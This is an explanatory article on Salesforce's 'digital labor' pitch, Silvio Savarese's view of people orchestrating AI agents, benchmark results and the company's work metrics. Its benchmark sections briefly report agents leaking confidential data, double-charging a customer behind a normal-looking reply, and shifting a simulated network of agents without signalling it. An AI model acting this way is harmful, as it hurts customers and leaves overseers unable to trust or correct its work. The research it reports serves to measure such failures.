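# Silvio Savarese on digital labor and how AI agents will change work

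## What do Savarese and Salesforce mean by "digital labor"?

Salesforce is an American software company whose main products help businesses keep track of their customers and run their sales and support. Since autumn 2024 it has also sold AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and it calls the work they do "digital labor". The phrase presents software as a workforce companies can deploy alongside their employees. Marc Benioff, the co-founder and chief executive, made it a slogan and uses it with investors, customers and the press. Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist, writes more about how agents work and what working with them will be like.

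Savarese came to business software from academic research on computer vision and robotics. After earning a doctorate in electrical engineering at Caltech, he became a tenured associate professor at Stanford, where he directed the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research. He moved to Salesforce in 2021. According to an older company profile, *Silvio Savarese*, he stayed on at Stanford as adjunct faculty. His research team works on a horizon of 6 to 18 months, according to his current Salesforce biography. That is short for a research group and keeps the work close to what the company can sell. In 2026 he joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

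Savarese and Benioff both speak for a company that sells agents. The interviewer in Chief Executive's *Marc Benioff On The Future Of AI* (2025) asked whether Benioff was "talking his book" and answered, "Of course." Savarese publishes his essays on Salesforce's website and tends to praise its products by name. Their claims about how different agents are from earlier software, or how much they are worth, may be true, but they are also sales arguments and need independent support.

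### Agents and copilots

In *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, Savarese defines agents as "software entities capable of performing tasks on their own" in the service of a goal. An AI agent uses an AI model to break the goal it receives into steps, then carries them out with tools such as a customer database search or a payment system. A copilot answers questions or makes suggestions but leaves the user to act. Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building and running AI agents, went on sale in October 2024.

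Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund. With a copilot, an employee opens the message, has the software draft a reply, corrects and sends it, and issues the refund. An agent handles the whole case without an employee. It reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, makes the payment and writes to the customer. Salesforce expects agents to take over refunds and other routine work from service staff, according to its *How Digital Labor Will Reshape the Enterprise* (2025). An agent that detects frustration in a customer would escalate the case, which means passing it to a person.

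*The Orchestration Era* is Forward Future's late 2025 write-up of an interview with Savarese at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. It paraphrases him as saying that agents act, while earlier tools assist or suggest. The interviewer then adds their own comparison, in which a copilot helps to fly the plane while an agent files the flight plan and adjusts the route.

Savarese has changed how he distinguishes assistants from agents. In Salesforce's *From Copilot to CoOrchestration* (2023), he counted Einstein Copilot, the company's new assistant, as an AI agent. A year later, in Salesforce's *The Rise of Large Action Models Heralds the Next Wave*, he separated the two by whom they serve, though he said both had "agency", the ability to act in pursuit of an assigned goal. An assistant learns one person's habits and keeps them private. AI agents, he wrote, "are built to be shared (and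 scaled)". They learn a team's practices and pass what they learn to other agents of their type.

The sharper contrast between agents and copilots also suited Salesforce commercially. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO wants to "break the hypnosis" coming from major AI vendors* (2024) reports that Benioff compared Microsoft's Copilot with Clippy, Microsoft's discontinued on-screen helper, at Dreamforce 2024, where Salesforce was promoting Agentforce. The refund case shows that agents and copilots do differ in who acts, though this looks more like a difference of degree than a boundary between two kinds of machine. Savarese's 2024 criterion may be more useful for understanding the word "labor", because it distinguishes an assistant that belongs to an employee from an agent that is responsible for a whole department and so has something closer to a job.

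### From software to labor

Benioff was using the term "digital labor" by November 25, 2024. In *How new digital workers will lead to an unlimited age* (2024), an essay for Time, which he owns, he argued that technology had until then given people tools for their work and was now supplying "intelligent, scalable digital labor" that performs tasks itself. On an earnings call in early December, about six weeks after Agentforce became available, he announced "the rise of digital labor" and called Salesforce its largest supplier (MarketBeat, *Salesforce Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). SiliconANGLE's *Dawn of digital labor* (2024) reported that the trend was at the core of the company's strategy by December 17, when it unveiled Agentforce 2.0.

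Benioff gave the best-known formulation a day later, in a podcast interview that Fortune published as *Agentic AI is a 'new labor model, new productivity model'* (2024). "Software is about to become digital labor," he said. He said digital workers would be "replacing, in some cases, our human workers", augmenting others, or doing jobs that nobody had done before. He added that he had very little expertise in these areas.

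Savarese took up the term in *The Agentic AI Era*, a Salesforce essay he wrote soon after the launch of Agentforce, mostly about how agents will cooperate with one another and with people. He wrote that almost any business can now "orchestrate not just human workforces, but digital labor as well", and he called agents a "workforce multiplier", which implies that they add to what an existing workforce can do. Benioff's emphasis on the December call was slightly different. He said productivity was "no longer tied to workforce growth", but he also spoke of agents that augment people, so the two hardly disagree.

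In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Benioff predicted that he and many of the other chief executives in the room would be the last to lead all-human workforces. Burleigh, in *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead*, quotes him as saying that they would be "managing not only human workers but also digital workers". The prediction sounds bolder than it is, because if an agent counts as a worker, a company with one agent has a mixed workforce, whatever has happened to its employees. Burleigh also reports Benioff as saying at Davos that the technology supports employees and does not replace them, which is hard to reconcile with the "in some cases" of the month before. Benioff had also been franker in his Time essay, where he wrote that nearly every job would change and some would go away.

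Another company tried this language before Salesforce. Burleigh recalls that Lattice, a maker of human-resources software, announced in summer 2024 that it would give "digital workers" official employee records, with goals and a manager. It dropped the plan three days later, after an online backlash.

The company's official definition is looser than the slogan. In *What Is Digital Labor?*, a Salesforce explainer, Lee first defines digital labor as technologies that mimic human decision-making. Lee later extends the term to all work that digital technologies facilitate, including the content that users post on online platforms, so it also covers a good deal of work by people. Lee uses "digital worker" only for a particular piece of software that handles complex tasks. Lee also acknowledges that digital labor lacks empathy, struggles with creative problem-solving and cannot take account of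 the long-term consequences of its actions, such as the effect on local employment.

Writing for a trade publication that covers Salesforce, Martin (2025) said more bluntly in *What Is Marc Benioff's 'Digital Labor' Movement?* that businesses want machines to do work that people now do.

### Wages as the yardstick

Once software counts as labor, sellers and investors can compare its price with wages. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 support employees who cost $60,000 each per year ($6 million in total), and their software costs $1,800 per employee ($180,000 in total). A vendor that sells tools to those employees competes for part of the $180,000, while a vendor whose product answers customers itself can ask for part of the $6 million, which is more than thirty times as large.

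Salesforce was built on subscriptions, but Benioff told Fortune that the new business model was payment per conversation. A vendor that charges this way doesn't lose income when a customer employs fewer people, as it would if it charged for each human user. Comparing software to workers also makes it natural to credit software with a share of a company's work. Benioff did so in June 2025, when he said that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025).

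Benioff gave his largest number in the same June interview, when he said that digital labor, including both agents and robots, would add up to $3 trillion to $12 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Salesforce Says AI Is Doing 30% of Its Coding and Customer Service*. The range seems to come from an earnings call that February. In MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Benioff mentions "arc slides" released over the weekend, in which "she" had put the digital labor revolution at anywhere from a few trillion dollars to $12 trillion. He was apparently referring to Cathie Wood and her investment firm, ARK Invest. Benioff said "I kind of agree with her" and added that the market was much bigger than software, but he offered no calculation of his own.

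Other figures have circulated at Salesforce, and they do not measure the same thing:

- In March 2025 the company wrote of a "$6 trillion digital labor market opportunity", in Salesforce's *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* (2025), and credited unnamed experts. The link leads to Salesforce's *Maximizing ROI with Agentforce*, a page offering a report by the analyst firm Futurum. There the $6 trillion is the value of the tasks that agents would automate by 2030.
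- Salesforce's *Digital Labor Economy* presents a later study, which Salesforce commissioned from the research firm IDC, with a global economic impact of $13 trillion by 2030. As Semjonova (2025), in *AI Labor Spending to Hit $3.34 Trillion by 2030, IDC Report Finds*, points out, that total is cumulative, and IDC expects cumulative spending of $3.34 trillion.

The gap between IDC's two numbers matters for interpreting Benioff's. Buyers ordinarily won't pay more for a machine to do a piece of work than they would pay people to do it, and Salesforce promotes agents partly on the ground that they cost less. Automating trillions of dollars' worth of tasks would therefore not produce trillions in sales. Salesforce's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $37.9 billion, so even the low end of Benioff's range is nearly eighty times the company's annual sales. Its data and AI products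 together had reached $900 million in annual recurring revenue. Benioff's range may still turn out to be right about the value of work that machines could do, but there is very little evidence for it as a forecast of what anyone will earn from agents.

### Augmentation and replacement

Software can reduce a company's wage bill by doing what employees did, but it can also do work that nobody was ever paid to do. Benioff's favorite examples are of the second kind. He told Fortune that hospitals have no staff to call patients after a scan and ask whether they have finished their medicine. On the December call, he described College Possible, a nonprofit that built a virtual college counselor, and illustrated the shortage of human counselors with California, which has about one for every 500 students. If no hospital or school would have hired people for this work, the agent adds labor without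 displacing any.

When AI is used for work that people already do, the effect is usually called augmentation or replacement. Augmentation means using AI to help the same people do more or better work, and replacement means using it to do the same work with fewer people, whether through layoffs, transfers or leaving jobs unfilled. In the Chief Executive interview, Benioff defined augmentation as "the ability for humans to do something they could not do". His example was a Gucci call center in Florence, where he had expected Salesforce's software to reduce the number of workers. Instead, he said, the staff began selling as well as answering complaints, and revenues rose by more than 30%.

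The two words can describe the same event at different levels, even though they sound like opposites. For example, the shop might have ten support employees who spend half their day on refunds and half on complaints that need judgment, and then install an agent that handles all the refunds.

The agent completely replaces people in the task of processing refunds, but it may well augment them in their jobs. Each employee now has the whole day for complaints, can resolve twice as many or spend twice as long on each, and perhaps has more interesting work. The number of employees the shop needs depends on the number of complaints, which the agent does not determine. If customers were waiting weeks for an answer, all ten employees still have plenty to do and the shop gives better service. If the ten were already keeping up, five can now do the work, and the shop may lay off the other five, move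 them to sales, or not replace people who leave.

Management also has a choice here. Benioff's Time essay cites David Autor, an MIT economist, for the hope that AI will open skilled work to more people. Autor told Bloomberg, in remarks excerpted by MIT News, that AI could be used "to try to automate people out of existence" or to make them more effective, and that much depends on how society invests in the technology.

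The three ways of shrinking the shop's support team affect its members very differently. A layoff is easy to see. A transferred employee keeps a job and the company's headcount stays the same, but the support team is half its former size and the sales department may hire fewer newcomers as a result. Unfilled jobs are the hardest to trace because nobody is dismissed. In its February 2025 article, Salesforce promised customers more output "without increasing headcount". That promise could apply to a firm that could never have afforded more staff or to one that would otherwise have hired fifty people. An outsider could tell them apart only by knowing the company's hiring plans before it bought the agents.

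## How does Savarese expect people and agents to share work?

Savarese expects agents to do most routine work while people direct them and decide the difficult cases. He explained this most fully in *The Agentic AI Era*, which Salesforce published on January 7, 2025. He describes three stages, named after kinds of music, in which agents cooperate more and more widely.

### From one agent to an ensemble

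In the "monophonic" stage, each agent has one specialized job, such as monitoring stock levels or sorting service requests. In the "polyphonic" stage, several agents inside one company work on the same case, and an orchestrator agent coordinates them and combines their results. In the "ensemble" stage, agents also deal with agents from outside the company. Savarese imagines a customer's personal agent looking for the best value on a rental car, while the rental company's agent tries to sell extras without losing the booking to a competitor.

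Savarese's example of the polyphonic stage is a loyal customer who wants to exchange an off-season item for another size. A service agent processes the request. An inventory agent looks for the right size in every location, a logistics agent works out how and when it could ship, and a billing agent reviews the customer's account and payment options. The orchestrator agent turns their findings into a reply. A person's job is then to "review, refine, and share" the reply with the customer, as Savarese writes on Salesforce's website.

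Savarese argues that dividing a case this way makes the system more reliable, because an agent with a narrow job makes up fewer facts, and more secure, because only certain agents handle sensitive data. He gives no measurements for either claim. Even narrow agents have to be very accurate, because the reply is right only if every part is right. If each of the four specialists were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all four would be right in about 81% of cases.

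### At the helm or in the loop

Savarese wants a "human at the helm" of AI agents, a phrase he credits to his colleague Paula Goldman. People at the helm set the rules for when agents must refer a case to them, leave routine tasks to the agents, and keep the high-stakes decisions. He wants to move past "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves or corrects a system's decisions before they take effect.

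The main reason seems to be the volume of decisions. Savarese expects companies to run agents that make thousands of decisions per second. If a company's agents made 1,000 decisions per second and a person needed one minute to check each, the company would need 60,000 people checking at all times.

The coat example doesn't fit this very well. A change of size is a very routine request, yet a person reads the reply before it goes out, and Savarese calls that person "the human at the helm". He uses the same phrase when employees see only the exchanges that agents escalate. He doesn't say which arrangement he has in mind for ordinary cases. The difference matters a great deal to employees, because the shop needs far fewer of them for the same number of coats if they don't have to read every reply.

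Escalation works only if an agent can detect that a case is beyond it, and Savarese makes this ability a condition of trust. He writes that a properly trained agent will "come to a human and ask for help" rather than guess, and his research team was exploring ways to train agents to do so. He also wants it to be clear who is accountable when an agent makes a consequential decision. Companies may need new roles, such as "AI Operations Officers", with authority to oversee agents and responsibility when something goes wrong. His other conditions include continuous monitoring, procedures for undoing mistakes and putting things right with customers, and new legal rules, since lawmakers did not write the existing ones for autonomous agents.

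### The person as orchestrator

Savarese returned to the subject in two interviews at Dreamforce 2025, though neither is ideal evidence. Forward Future's article mostly paraphrases him and includes only a handful of direct quotations. The other interview is a podcast episode from the media company Every, which labels it sponsored content in partnership with Salesforce. According to Every's summary, Savarese talked about using simulations to balance consistent results against greater autonomy.

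"The human becomes an orchestrator of those agents," Savarese told Forward Future. He expects people to set direction, make judgment calls, resolve conflicts and step in when an agent lacks information. They would also correct agents, which helps the agents improve. As tasks grow more complex, people may need help managing the agents, so orchestrator agents would take over some of the coordination.

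Savarese's most concrete example is a product manager who needs a prototype for a customer meeting. Normally the manager might have to wait for designers and developers. With agents, the manager describes an idea, looks at the result, says what is wrong with it and repeats this until the prototype is good enough. The manager can now do something previously out of reach, which is what Benioff means by augmentation.

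But designers and developers used to do this work. Suppose five developers each spend one day a week on prototypes. If product managers use agents to take over all of it, the agents augment the managers but remove a fifth of the developers' work, equal to one full-time job. Forward Future's writer adds that the developers are free to tackle harder problems, but doesn't quote Savarese saying so. As with the shop's support team, whether the company still needs all five depends on how much other work is waiting. Quick prototypes could also create work for them if the company builds more products as a result.

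Savarese also expects agents to act before anyone asks. An agent might listen to a sales conversation and bring up facts about the customer as they become relevant. In March 2026, Salesforce demonstrated a prototype that, according to Wall (2026) in *Two Axes, Three Big Bets*, sent talking points to a salesperson during a simulated call. Wall also notes that people still had to update the underlying sales material by hand. An agent like this takes over a little of the direction that Savarese reserves for people, because the salesperson no longer decides what to look up.

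### Checking agents' work all day

Forward Future raises the worry that people will trade one kind of drudgery for another and spend their days checking agents' reports. According to the article, Savarese acknowledged the risk but disputed the framing, saying people would give judgment and feedback throughout the process, not only at the beginning and end.

I doubt many employees would find this reassuring, since someone who steps in at five points may do more checking than someone who inspects the result once. Salesforce conceded in its predictions for 2026 that employees had to spend hours auditing agents meant to save them time, because the AI output was poor.

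How much checking remains depends on whether agents can flag their own failures. For example, an employee would need 1,000 minutes to handle 100 cases by hand at ten minutes each. If an agent gets 90 of them right, and the employee checks every case for three minutes and redoes the ten failures, the work takes 400 minutes, 300 of them spent checking. If the agent escalated exactly the ten cases it could not handle, the employee would need only 100 minutes and would not have to check the others.

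### How reliable are the agents?

Savarese's own research group produced some of the best early evidence. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025), which Savarese co-wrote with eight others, tested nine AI models in two imitation companies built in Salesforce's software and filled with more than 80,000 artificial records. The models attempted 19 kinds of task, such as routing a support case or spotting a sales quote that breaks company rules. In some tests the model received the whole request at once, while in others it talked to a customer, played by another AI model, who revealed information bit by bit.

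The best model completed about 58% of the tasks when it received all the information at the start and about 35% when it had to ask for it. It did much better at following set procedures, succeeding at least 83% of the time when it had the whole request. The researchers examined 20 of its failures and found that in nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed. The models also almost never refused to disclose confidential information. Explicit instructions made them refuse more often, but they often completed fewer tasks as a result. Huang and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026 with the same headline figures.

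These results support Savarese's idea of giving set procedures to agents and uncertain cases to people, but they cast doubt on agents' ability to escalate. Asking a customer a question differs from calling in a colleague, but both require the agent to notice that something is missing.

Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* draws a more commercial lesson, attributing the failures to "generic LLM agents" that lack a business platform and recommending Agentforce. It cites successes among Salesforce customers but gives no score for Agentforce on the same test.

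Agents do better on a newer Salesforce test, though its tasks are different. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which Savarese did not co-write, tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks in which the agent had to talk to a simulated customer and change business records correctly. The systems succeeded on 64% to 84% of the tasks. Customer support, the setting of the coat example, was by far the hardest area, with an average score of 56% and a best score of 68%. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable models, so the best agents available at the time could probably do better.

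In one of the failures, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice, but its reply to the customer looked fine. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points exposed the mistake. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined more closely, judging the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. An employee who reviews and refines the reply, as in Savarese's example, would miss errors like these unless they also checked the records.

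Companies also need agents that succeed every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026), a study from Microsoft and four universities, tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. The model was therefore dependable on nearly half the tasks and much less so on the rest. I find this fairly encouraging for Savarese's scheme, because a company could give agents the tasks they complete reliably, provided it can identify those tasks in advance.

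### Are the models "saturating"?

At a press conference on March 25, 2026, Savarese said that models keep growing but "their performance is fundamentally saturating", according to CIO's *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026). Agents still struggled with tasks of many steps and with cases that seldom appear in training data. His remedy is to have agents practice in a simulated company, where they can work through thousands of cases and receive rewards for good outcomes and penalties for mistakes. In Salesforce's announcement, he added that the problems that matter most for businesses "don't live at the model level anymore", a view that suits Salesforce's commercial interests because it sells the systems around the models.

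*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Savarese co-wrote, is a good test of the remedy. The researchers trained an openly available model on simulated business conversations. A smaller AI model played the customer, imitated the company's software and judged how many of the customer's questions the model being trained had resolved. The share resolved was used as the reward, and training made behavior that earned high rewards more likely.

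On a Salesforce benchmark of 97 tasks, practice raised the success rate from 79% to 87%. This closed about two-thirds of the gap with two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached 91%. The gain is useful to a company that wants to run its own model. *CRMWeaver* (2025) reports a much larger gain for a small model on CRMArena-Pro, from about 20% to 56% or 57%, though training on worked examples contributed more to it than trial and error did.

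The leading AI models kept improving quickly through 2026, so the claim that models in general are "saturating" has not held up. Results on business tasks are more mixed. GPT-5.5 failed only half as many of the 97 tasks as the older GPT-4.1. But the top eight systems in CRM-Agent-Bench finished within three points of one another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. On another test of business operations, the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 first with just 51.1%, and two Gemini models within a point of it. This could be a real plateau or a quirk of the tests.

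### When agents deal with other agents

The ensemble stage has the least evidence behind it. According to TechFinitive's *Salesforce launches AI Foundry as it doubles down on three “big bets”*, Savarese said in March 2026 that agents from different companies would need rules of conduct and ways to keep their negotiations within "the right legal and safe boundaries", as well as a shared technical protocol. Wall asks who decides when two agents disagree about a discount, and how anyone can audit decisions that run through several companies' systems.

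Experiments that Savarese and three colleagues published on December 4, 2026 suggest that these problems are hard. In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated the sale of a car, including its price, warranty and delivery date. When the researchers told the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most, that agent got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

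They also simulated networks of agents that post to a shared feed. A single persuasive agent could shift a whole network, yet agents openly admitted changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages. An employee reading the messages would have had little chance of noticing the shift, and a person at the helm can't intervene without some sign of trouble.

### Which human tasks would outlast better agents?

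Savarese would give some tasks to people because agents still do them badly, and others because someone has to be accountable for the result. If agents became much better, only the second reason would still apply.

The case for having people handle ambiguous cases, resolve conflicts and check output rests mostly on the first reason. So does the case for having them give feedback, though that work may pass to software sooner than Savarese suggests. In Forward Future's account, people teach agents the unwritten rules of professional work. In Koa's training, an AI model played the customers and judged the results, although people still wrote the specifications that structured the tasks. Salesforce's simulations partly automate the feedback that Savarese reserves for people.

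People's role in setting direction is more durable. A more capable agent may find better ways to raise a shop's sales, but the owners still have to decide whether they care more about higher sales or happier customers.

High-stakes decisions could stay with people or move to agents. A bank might let an employee decide whether to freeze an account because the employee has better judgment, a reason that no longer applies once an agent's judgment is better. The bank might also want an employee to decide because the customer deserves an explanation from someone who answers for the decision. That would still be a reason to use an employee, at least for as long as customers and the law demand such an explanation.

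However, accountability may not require many people. One AI Operations Officer could answer for thousands of decisions that agents made. If agents learn to handle all but the most serious cases, a company could keep people at the helm, as Savarese describes, with far fewer employees.

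## What does it mean to say that AI does 30% to 50% of Salesforce's work?

Savarese describes a division of work that companies are still moving toward, and Benioff has given a figure for how far Salesforce has gone. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June 2025 that "AI is doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce now," as quoted in The Star's *Marc Benioff says AI does 50% of Salesforce's work*. According to The Stack, he applied the range to functions such as engineering, coding, support and service, and said that people could "move on to do higher value work".

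The functions matter because "the work at Salesforce" suggests all of the company's work. If AI did 40% of the work in departments that employ half the staff, and none elsewhere, it would do about 20% of the company's work. Benioff has also described the same range as "productivity levels" in key functions, which is a different claim because a productivity gain compares what each employee produces now with what they produced before, not how today's work is divided between AI and people. Neither The Star nor The Stack reports how Salesforce measured the figure.

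In the same interview, Benioff said the company's AI agent had reached 93% accuracy in dealing with customers. That figure measures the quality of the agent's work, not how much of Salesforce's work it does. Salesforce's service agents handled their millionth support request that summer, according to TechTarget's *How Salesforce deploys its AI agents internally*. If 93% of those answers were accurate, about 70,000 were not and would need somebody to correct them.

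### 30% of the work or 30% more work

TechTarget asked Joe Inzerillo, Salesforce's chief digital officer, whether the true figure in Benioff's claim was 30% or 50%. Inzerillo called the number "defensible" and gave code as an example, saying Salesforce was probably writing about 30% more of it than before. But he said that, in his experience, "we're doing 30% more work" was a better description than agents doing 30% of the work.

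These two statements produce different shares. Suppose a department did 100 units of work before it had AI:

| What happens | People's work | AI's work | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 30 units | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| AI adds 30 units | 100 | 30 | 130 | 23% |
| AI adds enough for a 30% share | 100 | 43 | 143 | 30% |
| AI adds enough for a 50% share | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

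If people do the same amount of work as before and AI's share of the total is *s*, total output has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*). That is about 43% at the bottom of Benioff's range and 100% at the top. The 30% more work that Inzerillo described would give AI a 23% share, which is below the range he was defending.

The difference is large for employees. In the first row, people have 30% less to do, and the company has to find them other work or employ fewer of them. In the second row, nobody's work shrinks as long as the company has a use for the extra 30 units. The "productivity levels" version falls in between. If each employee produces 30% more, 77 people can do what 100 did before, and if each produces 50% more, 67 can. Even the smaller gain would let a company cut almost a quarter of a department if demand for its work did not grow.

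The second row could also describe a department where many people changed jobs. Inzerillo told TechTarget that agents were doing jobs that people used to do, and that those people had moved to engineering or deeper support work. If agents take over 30 units and the people who did them take on 30 new ones, the total is again 130 and AI's share is still 23%. The department's figures would be the same as if everyone had kept their old jobs, although some employees would have had to learn a new one.

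Inzerillo's example from sales shows how a gain of this kind might arise. A salesperson spends 40% of the day on research and hands 90% of that to an agent, though Inzerillo said he was "just picking numbers". The agent frees 36% of the day. If the salesperson gives all of it to customers, their time with customers rises from 60% of the day to 96%, an increase of 60%. Whether sales rise by a similar amount depends on the customers.

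### Why code and cases are poor units

All of this assumes that work comes in equal units and that we can tell who did each one. Benioff told Chang that AI had been a "partner" to him and another executive in writing the annual business plan, but it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the AI's share. Programming has the same problem. An engineer describes a feature, a coding tool such as Cursor writes it, and the engineer tests and corrects the result. Salesforce could credit the AI with every line it wrote or the engineer with the finished feature.

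Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much work gets done. A good programmer sometimes improves a program by deleting half of it, and much of the job is deciding what to build and finding out why something fails.

The choice of unit can make a large difference. Engineers at a software company might write twice as much code with AI but release only 20% more finished features, because colleagues still have to review and test everything. A count of code changes would be even less reliable, since an engineer can raise it by splitting one change into two.

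AI's share of the work depends on what we count. If we credit AI with the whole of each increase, its share would be 100/200, or 50%, measured by code, and 20/120, or about 17%, measured by features.

Inzerillo gave TechTarget a figure for code but not for finished software. If the number of features at Salesforce grew only a fifth as fast as the amount of code, the company's 30% increase in code would mean about 6% more features.

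Counting closed support cases has a similar weakness, because cases differ so much in difficulty. In early 2026, Salesforce wrote in *The Agentic Work Unit* that its AI support agents handled 96% of cases on their own. If 96 of every 100 cases would take an employee five minutes each and the other four would take two hours each, both groups would take 480 minutes, and agents that handled the 96 easier cases would be doing half of the work. Customers may also ask an agent questions that they would never have waited in line to ask a person, which adds cases without taking any work from employees.

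The same post gives a figure in hours, which are a better unit. Salesforce wrote that agents had saved its salespeople more than 50,000 hours of administrative work, but it did not say over what period. Twenty-five full-time employees work 50,000 hours in a year, at 2,000 hours each, which is a very small share of the work at a company with tens of thousands of employees.

### Agentic Work Units

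Since February 2026, Salesforce has promoted its own unit for measuring AI work, and customers had some need for one. In 2025 Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Stack that adoption of Agentforce had disappointed, partly because customers could not work out their return on investment. AI companies usually count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but a high token count may just reflect waste. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) mentions a leaderboard that Meta employees built to track their token use. Meta took it down after The Information reported that employees had used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

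Salesforce defines an Agentic Work Unit as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent". Its examples are processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning and invoking a tool. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) lists making decisions, updating records and triggering workflows.

These are steps, and what most people would call a task takes several of them. The agent in the refund example takes five steps, from reading the message to writing to the customer, which Salesforce could count as one unit or five depending on how it applies its definition. It might even count an extra unit if an agent made the payment twice by mistake. Axios warns that the measure could become "another vanity metric", since Salesforce designed the formula and no outsider audits it.

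The count also includes much more than customer service. Service agents accounted for 232 million of the 1.6 billion units in the quarter that ended in April 2026, or about one in seven, according to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*. The rest includes AI features in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging program, and agents that serve employees. Some of the Slack features, such as file summaries, are closer to a copilot than to an agent, because the employee still has to act on the summary.

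On December 2, 2026, Salesforce reported 7.2 billion units for the quarter that ended in October, up from a restated 4 billion the quarter before, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce had first reported 3.2 billion for that earlier quarter, in its August 2026 results. The restatement lowers the growth rate from 125% to 80%, so Salesforce probably didn't make it to exaggerate growth. EconoTimes doesn't give a reason, but Salesforce may have begun to count more products, since the August release covered "Agentforce and Slack" and EconoTimes refers more broadly to AI agents and features.

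Earlier figures had also changed. The figure for service agents rose from 129 million units to 232 million in one quarter, an 80% increase, but Salesforce reported the growth as 66%.

The December results also left out a more useful number, Agentforce's revenue. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Salesforce had published this figure separately in each of the previous four quarters, and credits the news site Semafor with first noticing its absence. Salesforce has not explained the omission in detail, and Faisal points out that it increasingly bundles agents into the licenses customers already buy, which makes their revenue harder to separate. Salesforce's 2026 update on its revenue reporting had already described Agentforce as "deeply embedded across every application".

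Revenue would help check the work units, because customers decide what they are willing to pay. In the August figures, Agentforce's annual recurring revenue was a little over $1.5 billion, or about $375 million per quarter. Dividing that by 4 billion units gives roughly 9 cents per unit. At $60,000 per year, an employee costs 9 cents for about 11 seconds of work. Either the typical unit is a very small piece of work or Salesforce charges far less than a person would cost, and probably both are true.

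Even a perfect count of these units would not update Benioff's percentage. Salesforce counts the units its software completes for all its customers, whereas Benioff was describing work inside Salesforce. Calculating a percentage also requires a count of the work people do, which Salesforce doesn't publish in the same units.

### A share and a multiplier

Savarese's phrase "workforce multiplier" is arithmetically compatible with Benioff's percentage. If people's work stays the same, a multiplier of 1.3 gives AI a share of 23% and a multiplier of 2 gives it 50%. But the phrase implies that some people stay, because a multiplier needs a workforce to multiply, whereas AI's share can rise to 100% and leave people nothing to do. The phrase leaves open how many people stay, because a company can also use a multiplier of 2 to get the same output from half the staff.

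Benioff's "higher value work" is vague, but it fits the direction-setting and judgment that Savarese thinks people should keep. Benioff has also sounded more like Savarese lately. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he spoke of "empowering humans and agents" when he presented the December 2026 results. He also told analysts that seats, the subscriptions customers buy for each employee who uses the software, were "durable". Salesforce therefore still has a strong interest in its customers keeping their staff.

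Benioff and Savarese differ more over how people and agents combine. To give AI a percentage, Benioff has to divide work cleanly between people and agents. In Savarese's scheme, they often work on the same case. In his coat example, five agents and one employee handle a single exchange. One could say that AI does five-sixths of that work, or that the employee, who reviews the reply, is responsible for all of it. Savarese cares mostly about who decides and who answers for mistakes, and neither is clear from a percentage. A company where AI does 50% of the work under close review may rely less on its agents' judgment than one where AI does 30% without review.

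Savarese does not appear to have publicly endorsed, disputed or explained the 30% to 50% figure. He published the essay that uses the phrase "workforce multiplier" more than five months before Benioff's interview, so the essay can't be a comment on the interview. His three stages describe how cooperation between agents might develop and include no estimate of how much work agents do.

In CRMArena-Pro, which Savarese and his colleagues released a month before the interview, even the best model's overall success rate was far below 93%. Both results could be correct. When TechTarget asked what Salesforce's service agent could do besides look up information, Inzerillo's first example was resetting passwords, which is much easier than most of the tasks the researchers tested. If the agents mainly did simple work like this in 2025, they could have been accurate 93% of the time and handled a large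 share of cases while doing a much smaller share of the work.

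## Have agents augmented or replaced Salesforce's own employees?

If AI does 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce, the company may need fewer people, or the same people may be getting more done. Staffing changes since late 2024 help show which is happening. Agents have clearly replaced some people in customer support, but the evidence from the rest of the company is more mixed.

### Benioff's argument against mass unemployment

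In July 2025, Benioff disagreed with chief executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had predicted that AI would displace huge numbers of office workers. *CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment* (Kahn, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI models are "maybe 50% or 60% accurate" by themselves, and reports his claim that Salesforce's data raises this to about 90%. He thought AI wasn't accurate enough to check itself, so "the human has to stay in the loop" to catch the remaining errors.

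Even if all of this is true, it shows only that a company needs some people. A support department whose AI agents get one answer in ten wrong still needs employees, but perhaps far fewer than before. Benioff was arguing against "wholesale replacement", and a company can cut thousands of jobs while keeping most of its workforce.

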